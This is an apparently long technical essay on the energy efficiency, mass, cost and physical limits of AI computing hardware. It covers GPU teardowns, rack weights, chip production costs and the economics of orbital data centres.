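*Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a memory bit made of a single whirlpool of current in a superconductor. Switching the bit takes an estimated five times the Landauer limit, at about 4 K. The claimed advantage over today's chips is a million-fold before cooling. A refrigerator that needed five times the ideal work would multiply the energy by about 370 and reduce the advantage to roughly 2,700-fold. That is still large, but it applies to one bit and excludes the wires and circuits needed to use it.

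Whole processors give a better idea of what to expect. In 2020, researchers at Yokohama National University demonstrated a 4-bit processor with about 20,000 junctions, built with adiabatic superconducting logic. They reported that each junction used 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ J per operation and estimated that such logic would be about 80 times as efficient as 7 nm transistors, counting the energy used for cooling. Thornton considers this the adiabatic technology with the most developed open design tools.

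Size is the main obstacle. Rubin has more than ten million times as many transistors as that processor has junctions, and superconducting memory takes up far more space per bit than ordinary memory. A large AI model would have to either fit in this bulky memory or be stored outside the refrigerator and sent to the chip through cables that let heat in.

### Analog computing in memory

Analog chips save energy by doing arithmetic where the numbers are stored. Each weight of a neural network is the electrical conductance G of one memory cell in a grid. The inputs are voltages V on the rows. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current of G × V, and the currents from all the cells in column j add up on a shared wire:

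I_j = Σ G_ij × V_i

A grid of 256 by 256 cells does 65,536 multiply-adds at once in this way, without moving any weights.

In 2023 IBM researchers reported a 14 nm chip with 64 such grids that did up to 9.8 × 10¹² operations per joule, with 8-bit inputs and outputs. Rubin does 7.6 to 9.7 × 10¹² in dense FP8, including the power for its separate memory stacks. The analog chip is therefore about as efficient, though its manufacturing process is several generations older. However, its weights are less exact than 8-bit digital numbers, and Rubin is about twice as efficient in FP4.

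Much of the energy goes into converting the signals. The rest of the computer is digital, so every input has to be converted to a voltage (or a pulse of a certain length) and every column current has to be converted back to a number. An exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers would need 24 bits. A converter that precise would use far too much energy, because each extra bit takes about four times as much when thermal noise sets the limit. Designers therefore accept about 8 bits. Larger grids do more multiplications per conversion, but they also accumulate more errors from the wires and cells.

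The chip's capacity also limits its uses. The 64 grids on IBM's chip together hold 4.2 million weights, so a model with a trillion parameters would fill about 240,000 chips. Reusing fewer chips for different parts of the model is impractical because rewriting the cells is slow and wears them out. Language models also multiply pairs of matrices that both change with every input, and these multiplications would have to run on digital circuits. Analog chips better suit small, fixed models, such as those that recognise speech on a device.

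### Thermodynamic hardware

Thermodynamic computers use the random thermal motion that other chips must suppress. Some statistical and AI methods need random samples from a complicated probability distribution, and a GPU does a lot of arithmetic to produce each one. A physical system in balance with its surroundings visits a state of energy E with a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT). If engineers can set the energies to match the desired distribution, reading the system's state gives a sample directly.

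The same principle can solve some problems in linear algebra. Suppose the energy of a circuit is ½xᵀAx, where x is a list of its voltages and A is a matrix set by its components. Thermal noise makes the voltages fluctuate, and their covariance, which describes how they vary together, is kT × A⁻¹, so measuring the noise for long enough gives the inverse of A. The start-up Normal Computing has inverted 8-by-8 matrices this way, using eight coupled circuits on a board. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so each additional decimal digit of precision requires 100 times as many samples.

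Extropic, another start-up, has made the largest claim for efficiency. In 2025 its researchers estimated that a chip full of noisy bits could generate small pictures of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. The estimate combines simulations of the whole chip with a model of its circuits, and no chip had generated the pictures at that energy. The task is also tiny by current standards. Most of the operations in today's language models are matrix multiplications, which noisy bits do not speed up, so developers would have to design and train a different kind of model to get this saving.

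## What AI hardware weighs and how little of it computes

Analog, superconducting and noise-based machines are all attempts to do more computing per joule. Compute per kilogram also depends on specific power (watts per kilogram), and therefore on what the mass is used for. In today's machines, nearly all of the mass carries away heat, brings in current or holds other parts in place. Throughput figures are dense FP16 peaks unless marked FP8.

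### Taking an A100 apart

Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *From FLOPs to Footprints*, report a chemical analysis of one A100, the 400 W GPU that NVIDIA sold before the H100. They separated the heatsink, the circuit board, the current regulators and the chip package, which holds the processor and its memory. They ground up each part, heated it to 500 °C to burn off the plastics, and dissolved small samples in acid. In a hot plasma, each element in a sample glows at its own wavelengths, and the brightness shows how much of it there is. Adding up the 32 elements they found gives these masses:

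| Part | Mass | Share | Main elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatsink | 1,326 g | 88.5% | copper (98%) |
| Circuit board | 148 g | 9.9% | copper (47%), iron (28%) |
| Chip package | 12.7 g | 0.8% | chromium (41%), silicon (29%), tin (17%) |
| Current regulators | 11.4 g | 0.8% | copper (53%), iron (19%) |
| Total | 1,498 g | 100% | copper (92%) |

Copper makes up 1,374 g of the total. The silicon in the chip package weighs 3.7 g, a quarter of one percent.

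A complete A100 weighs somewhat more than 1.5 kg, because that total leaves out the outer casing, the plastics that burned off and the oxygen in glass and ceramics, which this method does not measure. Some results for the smallest parts look strange. The analysis found 5.3 g of chromium in the chip package but only 0.08 g of copper, the usual material for a package's wiring. An error there would hardly change the total.

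The heatsink may make up a smaller share of an ordinary graphics card's weight. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026) assumes 53%, the default in a calculator from the French agency ADEME, and estimates that the heatsinks on three cards weigh 572 to 673 g each. Nobody weighed those heatsinks, so the A100 figure is better evidence.

The A100's heatsink stores little heat compared with what passes through it. At 400 W, 1.3 kg of copper would warm by about 0.8 °C every second if no air blew over it. The copper spreads the heat from a few square centimetres of silicon to fins with a much larger surface. Air cooling needs this larger surface because air holds little heat. If the coolant warms by 20 °C, removing 400 W takes about 17 litres of air per second, or 5 millilitres of water per second.

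Falk and colleagues use their analysis to convert training compute into hardware mass. They estimate that training GPT-4 took 1.73 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on outside reports about the model's design. At 35% of peak speed, this would take the entire lifetime output of about 5,000 A100s that each last one year, or 7.5 tonnes of GPUs. If each GPU lasted three years, 2.5 tonnes would be enough. They class 7 of the 7.5 tonnes as toxic because they count copper as toxic, and most of the copper is in heatsinks.

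### From the die to the transistors

The processor die is lighter still than the 3.7 g of silicon in the A100's package, which includes the memory. The H100's die has an area of 814 mm². Factories use wafers 0.775 mm thick, and silicon weighs 2.33 mg per cubic millimetre, so a die of full thickness weighs

814 × 0.775 × 2.33 ≈ 1,470 mg

or about 1.5 g. The transistors sit at its surface. If their layer is 100 nm thick (an assumed round figure), it weighs 814 × 0.0001 × 2.33, or 0.19 mg.

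The metal wires above the transistors, together with their insulator, weigh about 19 mg, a hundred times as much as the transistors, assuming they are 5 micrometres thick and on average twice as dense as silicon. Everything on the die that switches or carries a signal therefore makes up a little over 1% of its mass.

The rest is plain silicon. It keeps the wafer from breaking in the factory and conducts heat from the transistors to the cooler. Manufacturers already grind most of it away when they stack dies.

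It takes about 1 joule to warm 1.5 g of silicon by 1 °C, so without a cooler, the H100's die would start warming by almost 700 °C a second at 700 W. If it kept running, it would reach silicon's melting point in about three seconds. It would actually warm slightly more slowly, because some of the 700 W heats the memory instead.

### Why heavier boards come with more power

NVIDIA sells its GPUs to server makers on boards of eight, together with the switch chips that link them. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* lists the H100 board's weight as 24 kg and its typical power use as 5,600 W. NVIDIA gives the B200 board's weight as 32 kg and says its eight GPUs can together use up to 8,000 W. The weights appear to include heatsinks, since NVIDIA's documents for both boards list thermal components among the parts.

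The H100 board does 7.9 PFLOP/s, or 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per kilogram. The B200 board does 18 PFLOP/s, or 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per kilogram, 1.7 times as much. By the first identity, this gain is the product of a 1.6-fold rise in efficiency, from 1.4 to 2.25 × 10¹² FLOP/J, and a rise of only 1.07-fold in specific power, from 233 to 250 W/kg.

Specific power hardly changed because a board that uses more power needs a heavier heatsink. The A100's heatsink weighs 3.3 g for each watt the GPU uses. The B200 board weighs 8 kg more than the H100 board and uses 2,400 W more, which is also 3.3 g per added watt. The match is partly luck, since the B200 board also carries more memory and larger chips. But if air cooling takes about 3.3 g of heatsink per watt, specific power cannot exceed about 300 W/kg, even if everything else weighs nothing. As long as that holds, engineers can substantially raise compute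 per kilogram only by raising FLOP/J.

A part's mass is a poor guide to how hard it is to make. According to NVIDIA, memory and other chips account for 67% of the greenhouse gas emissions from making an H100 board and 77% for a B200 board. The thermal components, which probably make up most of the weight, account for 18% and 12%.

### Servers

A server adds ordinary processors, drives, network cards, power supplies and a steel case to the GPU board. Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications* list one eight-GPU server at about 90 kg with H100s and 92 kg with B200s. The B200 version does 2.2 times as much computing per kilogram. This gain is larger than for the board alone because the rest of the server stays the same.

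The server gains only 2 kg even though the B200 board is 8 kg heavier, probably because this model uses liquid cooling, with thin metal plates in place of the tall heatsinks. The server is 219 mm high. NVIDIA's own air-cooled H100 server is 356 mm high and weighs 130 kg, according to NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*. At its maximum power of 10.2 kW, that server has a specific power of 78 W/kg, a third of the board's.

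### What fills a rack

The server maker HPE lists its version of NVIDIA's GB300 rack at about 3,300 lb (1,500 kg) including coolant, or about 21 kg for each of its 72 GPUs. Lenovo builds a rack to the same NVIDIA design and lists weights for some of the parts, so combining the two sources gives a rough breakdown of the rack's mass.

| Part | Mass | Share of 1,500 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs | 522 kg | 35% |
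| 9 trays of switches that link the GPUs | 153 kg | 10% |
| Empty rack | 185 kg | 12% |
| 2 management switches | 23 kg | 2% |
| Power shelves, copper bar, cables, pipes, coolant | about 610 kg (the remainder) | 41% |

The last row is the least certain because it is one maker's total weight minus the weight of another maker's parts, and HPE's rack is about 20 cm taller than Lenovo's.

Power shelves convert mains electricity to direct current at 50 volts. HPE's rack has eight 33 kW shelves, which total 264 kW, but the rack is rated at only 132 kW. Half of the shelves are enough to run it, and the other half are there in case some fail. NVIDIA (2025) describes the same arrangement for the earlier GB200 rack, which uses about 120 kW.

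A rack that uses 132 kW at 50 volts draws 2,640 amperes through a copper bar at its back. Lenovo puts power shelves at both the top and the bottom of the rack, so if they share the load equally, no part of the bar carries more than about 1,320 amperes, just under its rating of 1,400. The bar has to be thick because the heat it produces grows with the square of the current. Close to the chip, the voltage is lower, so the same power requires much more current. A GPU that uses 1,400 W at about 0.7 volts draws 2,000 amperes, about three quarters of what the whole rack draws at 50 volts.

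**Cooling.** In Lenovo's rack, liquid removes about 90% of the heat. The liquid runs through metal blocks called cold plates, which sit on the processors. Fans cool the drives, network plugs and some power electronics, and each compute tray has eight fans.

Lenovo specifies 59 litres of coolant a minute if the coolant enters at 25 °C, and 177 litres if it enters at 45 °C. If 90% of the rack's 135 kW goes into the water, the water leaves at about 55 °C in both cases. Using warmer water saves the electricity for chillers, but requires three times the flow and eight times the pressure. HPE supplies a separate unit of pumps and heat exchangers for up to eight racks, and the 1,500 kg does not include its weight.

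**Wiring.** Copper cables at the back of the rack connect every GPU to every switch tray. The nine switch trays in a GB200 rack have 1,296 ports in total, according to NVIDIA's description. Assuming each port uses four pairs of copper wires, and each wire is a metre long and 0.4 mm across, the copper weighs about 12 kg. Shielding, plugs and the frames that hold the cables add to that, but signal wiring is still a small part of the rack's weight.

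**Silicon.** The same calculation as for the H100 gives about 210 g for the 144 dies in the rack's 72 GPUs and 27 mg for their transistor layers, about the weight of a grain of rice. The rack weighs about 56 million times as much as those layers.

### The Rubin rack

The weight of the Rubin rack is less certain. Hashrate Index, a company blog, gives its weight as about 4,000 lb (1,800 kg) and its power as about 190 or 230 kW, depending on the setting. Gigabyte rates NVIDIA's rack at up to 240 kW, which is consistent with the higher figure. The throughput is more certain because NVIDIA itself lists it, at 288 PFLOP/s.

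If the weight is right, the Rubin rack does 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FP16 FLOP/s per kilogram, 1.3 times as much as the GB300 rack. The gain comes from higher power per kilogram, which rose from 88 to 127 W/kg, while FP16 efficiency fell slightly. So the pattern of the two boards does not hold for liquid-cooled racks, which can use more power without a proportional increase in metal. NVIDIA has also removed the fans and internal cables from the trays. In FP8, where efficiency did improve, compute per kilogram rose 2.9-fold.

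The table lists every level. The top two rows include the H100's full 700 W, while the compute tray figure includes only the power of its GPUs and CPUs.

| Level | Mass | PFLOP/s | W/kg | FLOP/s per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 transistor layer | 0.19 mg | 0.99 | 3.7 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10²¹ |
| H100 die | 1.5 g | 0.99 | 4.8 × 10⁵ | 6.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| A100 with heatsink | 1.5 kg | 0.31 | 267 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
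| Board, eight H100s | 24 kg | 7.9 | 233 | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Board, eight B200s | 32 kg | 18 | 250 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| GB300 compute tray, four GPUs | 29 kg | 10 | 214 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Lenovo server, eight H100s | 90 kg | 7.9 | not listed | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Lenovo server, eight B200s | 92 kg | 18 | not listed | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| NVIDIA server, eight H100s | 130 kg | 7.9 | 78 | 0.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| GB300 rack, 72 GPUs | 1,500 kg | 180 | 88 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
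| Rubin rack, 72 GPUs | about 1,800 kg | 288 | 127 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |

Most of the fall in compute per kilogram happens close to the chip. For the H100, it drops about 8,000-fold from the transistor layer to the die and another 2,000-fold from the die to the board. The rest of the server reduces it another four- to fivefold. Removing all the steel, fans and power supplies from a server would therefore help much less than finding a lighter way to cool the chips. The figures for the transistor layer and the die are not realistic targets, since nobody could deliver gigawatts to a kilogram of silicon or remove the heat.

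### How the brain compares

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on about 20 W, or 14 W/kg. Nobody can measure its throughput in FLOP/s, but in 2020 Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated how much computing a machine would need to do what the brain does. One of his methods starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each synapse passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, and imitating the effect of each signal might take 1 to 100 FLOPs. Multiplying the low values gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 10¹⁷. Carlsmith judged overall that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

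If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per kilogram and 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J. In FP8, the Rubin rack does the same per kilogram but uses nine times as much energy per operation. In FP16, it does about a quarter as much per kilogram as the brain and uses 40 times as much energy per operation. It is unclear which format is the fairer comparison, because nobody knows how precisely a machine would have to imitate a synapse.

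Estimates of the brain's computing speed range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and this range affects the comparison far more than the choice of number format does. At the low estimate, the rack in FP8 does about 100 times as much computing per kilogram as the brain and is 11 times as energy-efficient. At the high estimate, it does about a hundredth as much computing per kilogram and is about 1/900 as energy-efficient. The brain is therefore weak evidence about how much better hardware could become.

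Carlsmith put the probability that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at below 10%. The Landauer limit gives this some support. At body temperature, the brain's 20 W can erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a FLOP corresponds to ten erasures, as Forethought assumed for chips, the brain could do no more than about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. However, a digital imitation might need many more operations than the brain itself.

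The comparison also depends on which supporting parts are counted. The 1,500 kg of a GB300 rack includes its power supplies and coolant, while the brain's 1.4 kg leaves out the heart, lungs and gut that supply it with energy and carry off its heat. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is only 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per kilogram of a 70 kg body, less than a tenth of the Rubin rack's FP16 speed per kilogram.

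Synapses fill much of the brain's volume, whereas a chip's transistors occupy one thin layer. The brain can have working parts throughout its volume because it produces so little heat. An H100 die produces more than 30,000 times as much heat per kilogram, which is why stacking many layers of transistors is so hard. Blood vessels carry heat out of the brain, as liquid channels between layers would in a chip.

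### The quantum ceiling

Quantum mechanics limits how many operations a kilogram of anything can do per second. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann argued that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ J s). That is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram.

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin derived a more exact limit in 1998. They considered how fast a system can change from one state to another that a measurement can always tell apart from the first, as a bit does when it flips. If the system's average energy above its lowest possible level is E, they proved that the change takes at least

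t = h ÷ 4E

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer that uses all of its mass as energy. One kilogram is equivalent to 9.0 × 10¹⁶ J by E = mc², so the computer can make at most 4E/h, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, such changes per second. Each FLOP takes many of these changes, so the limit in FLOP/s is a few orders of magnitude lower.

To reach this speed, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd's computer would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees. A solid computer would have far less energy available for computing. If each atom in a kilogram of silicon contributed 1 electronvolt, roughly the energy scale of a chemical bond, the same formula would allow about 2 × 10⁴⁰ changes per second.

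Individual switches are also far slower than the quantum limit allows. Keeping a bit reliable on a chip like Rubin requires an energy barrier of 65 kT. With that much energy, the quantum limit would allow a switch to change state in 0.6 femtoseconds. Rubin's clock cycle is about 700,000 times as long.

Heat becomes a problem long before a computer reaches any of these speeds. The theorem concerns the energy a computer contains, which a perfect reversible machine could reuse forever. But real machines make errors, and correcting them erases information, which releases heat. If every operation at Lloyd's maximum speed erased one bit at 300 K, each kilogram would give off 1.6 × 10³⁰ W, about 4,000 times the power of the Sun. Even if only one operation in a billion erased a bit, a kilogram would give off tens of millions of times as much power as humanity uses.

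Cooling sets a much lower limit than Lloyd's quantum limit. At the Rubin rack's 127 W/kg, the Landauer limit allows 4.4 × 10²² bit erasures per second for each kilogram, about 28 orders of magnitude fewer than Lloyd's maximum number of operations. If each FLOP takes ten erasures, the limit is 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s per kilogram, about six million times the rack's current FP8 rate. If engineers could remove 10 kW from each kilogram, the cooling limit would rise 80-fold but remain 26 orders of magnitude below the quantum limit.

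## Making computing hardware cheaper and lighter

An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and its share of an eight-GPU board weighs 3 kg with the heatsink. That comes to about $10,000 per kilogram. The hardware costs far more than the electricity it uses, so cheaper hardware could make computing cheaper even if chips became no more efficient. Lighter hardware saves money mainly when someone has to pay to move it, such as into orbit.

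### What a kilogram costs

The H100's price had fallen to $26,000 by 2025. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the newer B200 implies a price of about $32,000. Each B200's share of its board weighs 4 kg.

Whole machines cost less per kilogram because they contain more steel and copper. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* prices NVIDIA's server with eight H200s, a later version of the H100, at about $450,000. Epoch AI estimates that IT hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, or $30 per watt. At that rate, a 132 kW GB300 rack costs about $4.0 million and a 230 kW Rubin rack about $6.9 million. The Rubin figure is a rough guide to 2026 prices, since the price per watt may have changed.

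| Item | Price | Mass | Price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 with its share of the board, 2023 | $30,000 | 3 kg | $10,000 |
| H100 with its share of the board, 2025 | $26,000 | 3 kg | $8,700 |
| B200 with its share of the board | $32,000 | 4 kg | $8,000 |
| NVIDIA server, eight H200s | $450,000 | 130 kg (as for H100s) | $3,500 |
| GB300 rack | $4.0 million | 1,500 kg | $2,600 |
| Rubin rack | $6.9 million | about 1,800 kg | $3,800 |
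| Smartphone (assumed) | $800 | 0.2 kg | $4,000 |
| Laptop (assumed) | $1,200 | 1.4 kg | $860 |
| Car (assumed) | $40,000 | 1,700 kg | $24 |
| Copper (assumed) | | | $12 |

Per kilogram, a rack of AI chips costs about as much as a smartphone and more than 100 times as much as a car. At a car's price per kilogram, an H100 would cost $72.

Making more AI hardware would not necessarily bring its price per kilogram close to that of cars. Cars are mostly steel, and a GPU's price per kilogram depends heavily on how much cheap metal comes with it. If a B200's heatsink weighs 3.3 kg, an estimate based on the A100's heatsink mass per watt, removing it would raise the price per kilogram almost sixfold but barely change the price of the chip. The cost of making each part is a better guide to how far prices could fall.

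### Where the money goes

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that NVIDIA keeps about 80% of the B200's price as gross margin. The table combines figures from that analysis with the inputs given in Epoch AI's description of its method.

| Part of a B200's price | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | 9% |
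| Packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Two processor dies | about $900 | 3% |
| Failed packages, power parts, board, testing | about $1,500 | 5% |
| NVIDIA's gross margin | about $25,600 | 80% |
| Implied price | about $32,000 | 100% |

A finished wafer costs about $17,000 and fits about 65 dies of 800 mm². If 60% of them work, each good die costs about $440. Memory costs about $15 per gigabyte. Failures late in production are expensive because a package that fails its test wastes two good dies and all its memory. If 80% of packages pass, these losses add more than $900 to the cost of each package that NVIDIA can sell.

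Raw materials hardly matter. If the whole 4 kg were copper, it would cost about $50, less than 0.2% of the price.

The gross margin also covers chip design and software, so only part of it is profit. Epoch AI says NVIDIA's real margin is probably below 80%, because NVIDIA sells most Blackwell chips as part of larger systems that have lower margins.

Across the whole industry, AI chips also sell for much more than they cost to produce. Buyers spent about $196 billion on them in 2025, based on the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly figures. According to Epoch AI, the parts in chips from the four largest Western designers cost $52 billion, or about 27% of that spending. The parts' share would be lower for NVIDIA alone, because the $196 billion counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers.

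Google's chips give an idea of what buyers could gain without NVIDIA's margin. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, with performance measured as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An outside customer would have to pay Google a margin too, so part of this advantage exists only for Google.

Competition could therefore lower prices severalfold without any advance in manufacturing. Memory is the main obstacle to lowering prices below the current production cost. Its share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Processor dies stayed at 13 to 14%, so even getting them for free would cut component spending by only about an eighth. The $6,400 also includes the profit margins of memory makers and TSMC, but these are unlikely to shrink soon because memory is in short supply.

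### When electricity becomes the larger cost

Running an H100 at 700 W for five years takes 30,660 kWh. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $3,070, a tenth of the chip's 2023 price. The table shows how the total cost of the chip and its electricity changes if the chip gets cheaper but no more efficient.

| Price per kg | H100 price | Five years of electricity | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
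| $10,000 | $30,000 | $3,070 | $33,070 | 1× |
| $1,000 | $3,000 | $3,070 | $6,070 | 5.4× |
| $100 | $300 | $3,070 | $3,370 | 9.8× |
| free | $0 | $3,070 | $3,070 | 10.8× |

A tenfold fall in price gives half of the possible gain, and another tenfold fall gives most of the rest. The B200 costs $6,400 to produce and uses $4,380 of electricity over five years at 1,000 W, so its production and electricity costs are already close.

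So far, buyers have gained almost nothing from this route. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did in 2016 and uses 4.7 times as much power, so the price per watt has risen by about 18%. Performance per dollar still rose 37-fold, counting bits as above, because chips now do much more computation per watt. Across all AI chips sold, performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, again mostly from better chips at a similar price per watt.

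Even if chips were free, a data centre would still have costs besides electricity. Epoch AI models a one-gigawatt American site full of GB200 racks and estimates its total cost at $8.5 million per megawatt per year. Electricity accounts for $0.59 million of that, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that draw 71% of their maximum power on average, and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads.

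The buildings, transformers and cooling plant cost more. Epoch AI estimates that everything other than IT hardware costs $14 million per megawatt, or about $1.8 million a year when spread over the facility's life with the cost of capital included. Even if IT hardware were free, each megawatt would therefore still cost about $2.4 million a year, and computing would become 3.5 times cheaper instead of 11 times. To cut costs further, operators would need cheaper buildings and power equipment, or chips that use less power and so need less of both.

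Making hardware last longer lowers annual costs, just as making it cheaper does. In the same model, the site costs about $13 billion a year if its IT equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. But the older chips would have to remain worth running, even though newer ones do far more computing with the same electricity and floor space.

If hardware became extremely cheap, operators could also reduce the electricity bill by buying more of it and running it slowly. At its lowest voltage, Dally's test chip uses 5.2 times less switching energy, but the same work takes almost 12 times as much silicon. Running at that voltage saves money only when the hardware costs less than about 8% as much as its electricity. For the H100, that is a price below about $240, or 1/125 of its 2023 price. Smaller reductions in voltage would save money at higher hardware prices.

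### How much mass engineers could remove

An A100 without its heatsink weighs about 170 g, or 0.43 kg per kilowatt, while a B200 board with heatsinks weighs 4 kg per kilowatt. Cooling the chips without heatsinks could therefore eliminate most of the weight.

Direct liquid cooling could cut a B200 GPU's share of the board's mass from 4 kg to about 1.2 kg, assuming a 0.5 kg cold plate replaces its heatsink. But the heat still has to reach the outside air, so pumps, pipes, coolant and heat exchangers elsewhere in the building add back part of the saved mass. The whole site may still be lighter, because water carries heat much better than air.

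**A higher distribution voltage** would make a GB300 rack less than 2% lighter. The rack distributes power at 50 volts, and no part of its copper bar has to carry more than about 1,320 amperes if power enters equally at both ends. Assuming 2 amperes per square millimetre, each conductor needs a cross-section of 660 mm², so a supply and a return conductor, each 2 m long, weigh about 24 kg together. At 800 volts, the current would be 16 times smaller and the copper would weigh under 2 kg. Moving the power shelves to a separate cabinet would take more mass out of the rack, but would not reduce the total mass of the equipment.

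Grinding an H100 die from 0.775 mm to 0.05 mm thick would save 1.4 g out of 3 kg. It would also cool the transistors by about 5 °C if the heat were evenly spread, because heat would escape more easily. The benefit would be smaller in practice because thick silicon helps spread heat away from hot spots.

**Wafer-scale chips.** A manufacturer can leave a wafer whole instead of cutting it into dies, as the American company Cerebras does. The largest square that fits on a standard wafer has the area of 55 H100 dies and weighs about 80 g. Such a chip needs no separate packages and far fewer boards and cables. In the A100, the board and package make up about 11% of the mass. The square would give off 39 kW of heat if it used as much power per unit area as an H100, so its cooler would still be much heavier than the silicon.

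These savings would hardly lower prices on Earth, because the copper in a heatsink costs about $40.

### The mass of a computing satellite

Every kilogram of computing hardware sent into orbit adds to the cost of launch. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Project Suncatcher, Google's plan to put its AI chips on satellites to take advantage of the sunlight in orbit. The satellites would follow the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. A solar panel there can collect up to eight times as much energy per year as one on the ground at mid-latitudes.

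Cooling is harder than on Earth, because a vacuum has no air or water to take the heat. A satellite can only radiate it away:

P = ε × F × σ × A × T⁴

P is the heat removed, A is the radiator's area and T is its temperature in kelvins. ε measures how well the surface radiates, F is the share of its view open to space, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W per square metre per K⁴. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, uses ε = 0.9 and F = 0.85, so a radiator at 350 K (77 °C) removes 651 W per square metre. Warming from the Sun and the Earth raises the required area to 2.5 m² per kilowatt of computing in Turyshev's main example.

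A hotter radiator can be smaller. At 370 K it radiates 25% more heat per square metre than at 350 K, so chips that tolerate high temperatures save weight. Thinner dies would also help if they let the radiator run hotter. Running it 5 °C hotter could make it about 5% smaller, which would save far more mass than removing the silicon itself.

| Part | kg per kW | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 4–9 | *Satellite GPU Capacity Scaling* |
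| Radiators | 5–25 | Turyshev: 2.5 m² at 2–10 kg/m² |
| Solar panels | 6–33 | Turyshev: 30–165 W/kg, before losses and ageing |
| Whole satellite, Turyshev | 34–59 | calculated design |
| Whole satellite, *The $200/kg Threshold* | 21–78 | calculated design, 41 as the reference case |
| Starlink V2 mini | about 20 | estimated from panel area |
| SpaceX's AI satellites | 10 | Elon Musk's target |

The computing hardware is a small part of the total, at 15 to 25% according to *Satellite GPU Capacity Scaling*, compared with 30 to 50% for the solar panels. A related page, *Compute Hardware Mass per kW_IT*, takes the B200 board's 4 kg per kilowatt as a floor for the GPU hardware. That floor is too high, because most of the board's mass is probably heatsinks that a satellite would not carry. But even reducing the hardware to 1 kg per kilowatt would make a satellite of 40 kg per kilowatt only about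 8% lighter. Replacing the heatsinks with radiators also adds mass, since a heatsink weighs about 3.3 kg per kilowatt and a radiator at least 5.

Musk's target for mass per kilowatt is much lower than that of the calculated designs. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) quotes Musk as expecting 100 kW from each ton of satellite, or about 10 kg per kilowatt. Even with the best values in Turyshev's ranges, solar panels and radiators alone come to 11 kg per kilowatt, before adding chips, structure or thrusters. To meet the target, SpaceX would need panels or radiators lighter than any in those ranges.

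SpaceX's existing satellites suggest that it can build lighter than most. Google's team estimates that a Starlink V2 mini weighs 575 kg and generates 28 kW, while van Berkel uses 800 kg and 40 kW. Both come to about 20 kg per kilowatt, as do van Berkel's figures for the larger V3. However, van Berkel found that the V2 mini would need radiators two to three times as large to get rid of all that power continuously. An AI version would therefore be heavier, unless its panels also improved.

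Google's paper describes 81 of the company's satellites flying within 1 km of a central point at an altitude of 650 km, about 100 to 200 m from their nearest neighbours. It doesn't give the satellites' mass.

### What launch costs

Google's team puts today's launch price at $3,600 per kilogram, based on SpaceX's Falcon 9. The consulting firm BCG puts it at about $1,500 and expects perhaps $100 once large rockets are fully reusable.

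| Launch price per kg | Launch cost per kW at 20 kg/kW | At 40 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|
| $3,600 (Falcon 9, Google's figure) | $72,000 | $144,000 |
| $1,500 (BCG, current) | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| $200 (Google's projection for about 2035) | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| $100 (BCG, future) | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| $8 (fuel alone, Google's estimate) | $160 | $320 |

The IT hardware costs about $30,000 per kilowatt. At current prices, launch would cost as much as the hardware or several times more.

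Google's team arrives at $200 per kilogram in two ways. The first extrapolates SpaceX's learning curve, in which the price has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass launched doubled. When the Falcon Heavy rocket appeared, the price was $1,800 per kilogram and SpaceX had launched 400 tonnes. If the trend continued from there, the price would reach $200 after another 370,000 tonnes. That is about 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's next rocket, or 180 a year for a decade.

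This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and customers' prices have not followed the curve since. SpaceX has by now launched well over 1,600 tonnes, so two doublings should have brought the price below $1,200. Its costs may have fallen further than its prices, because it has had few competitors.

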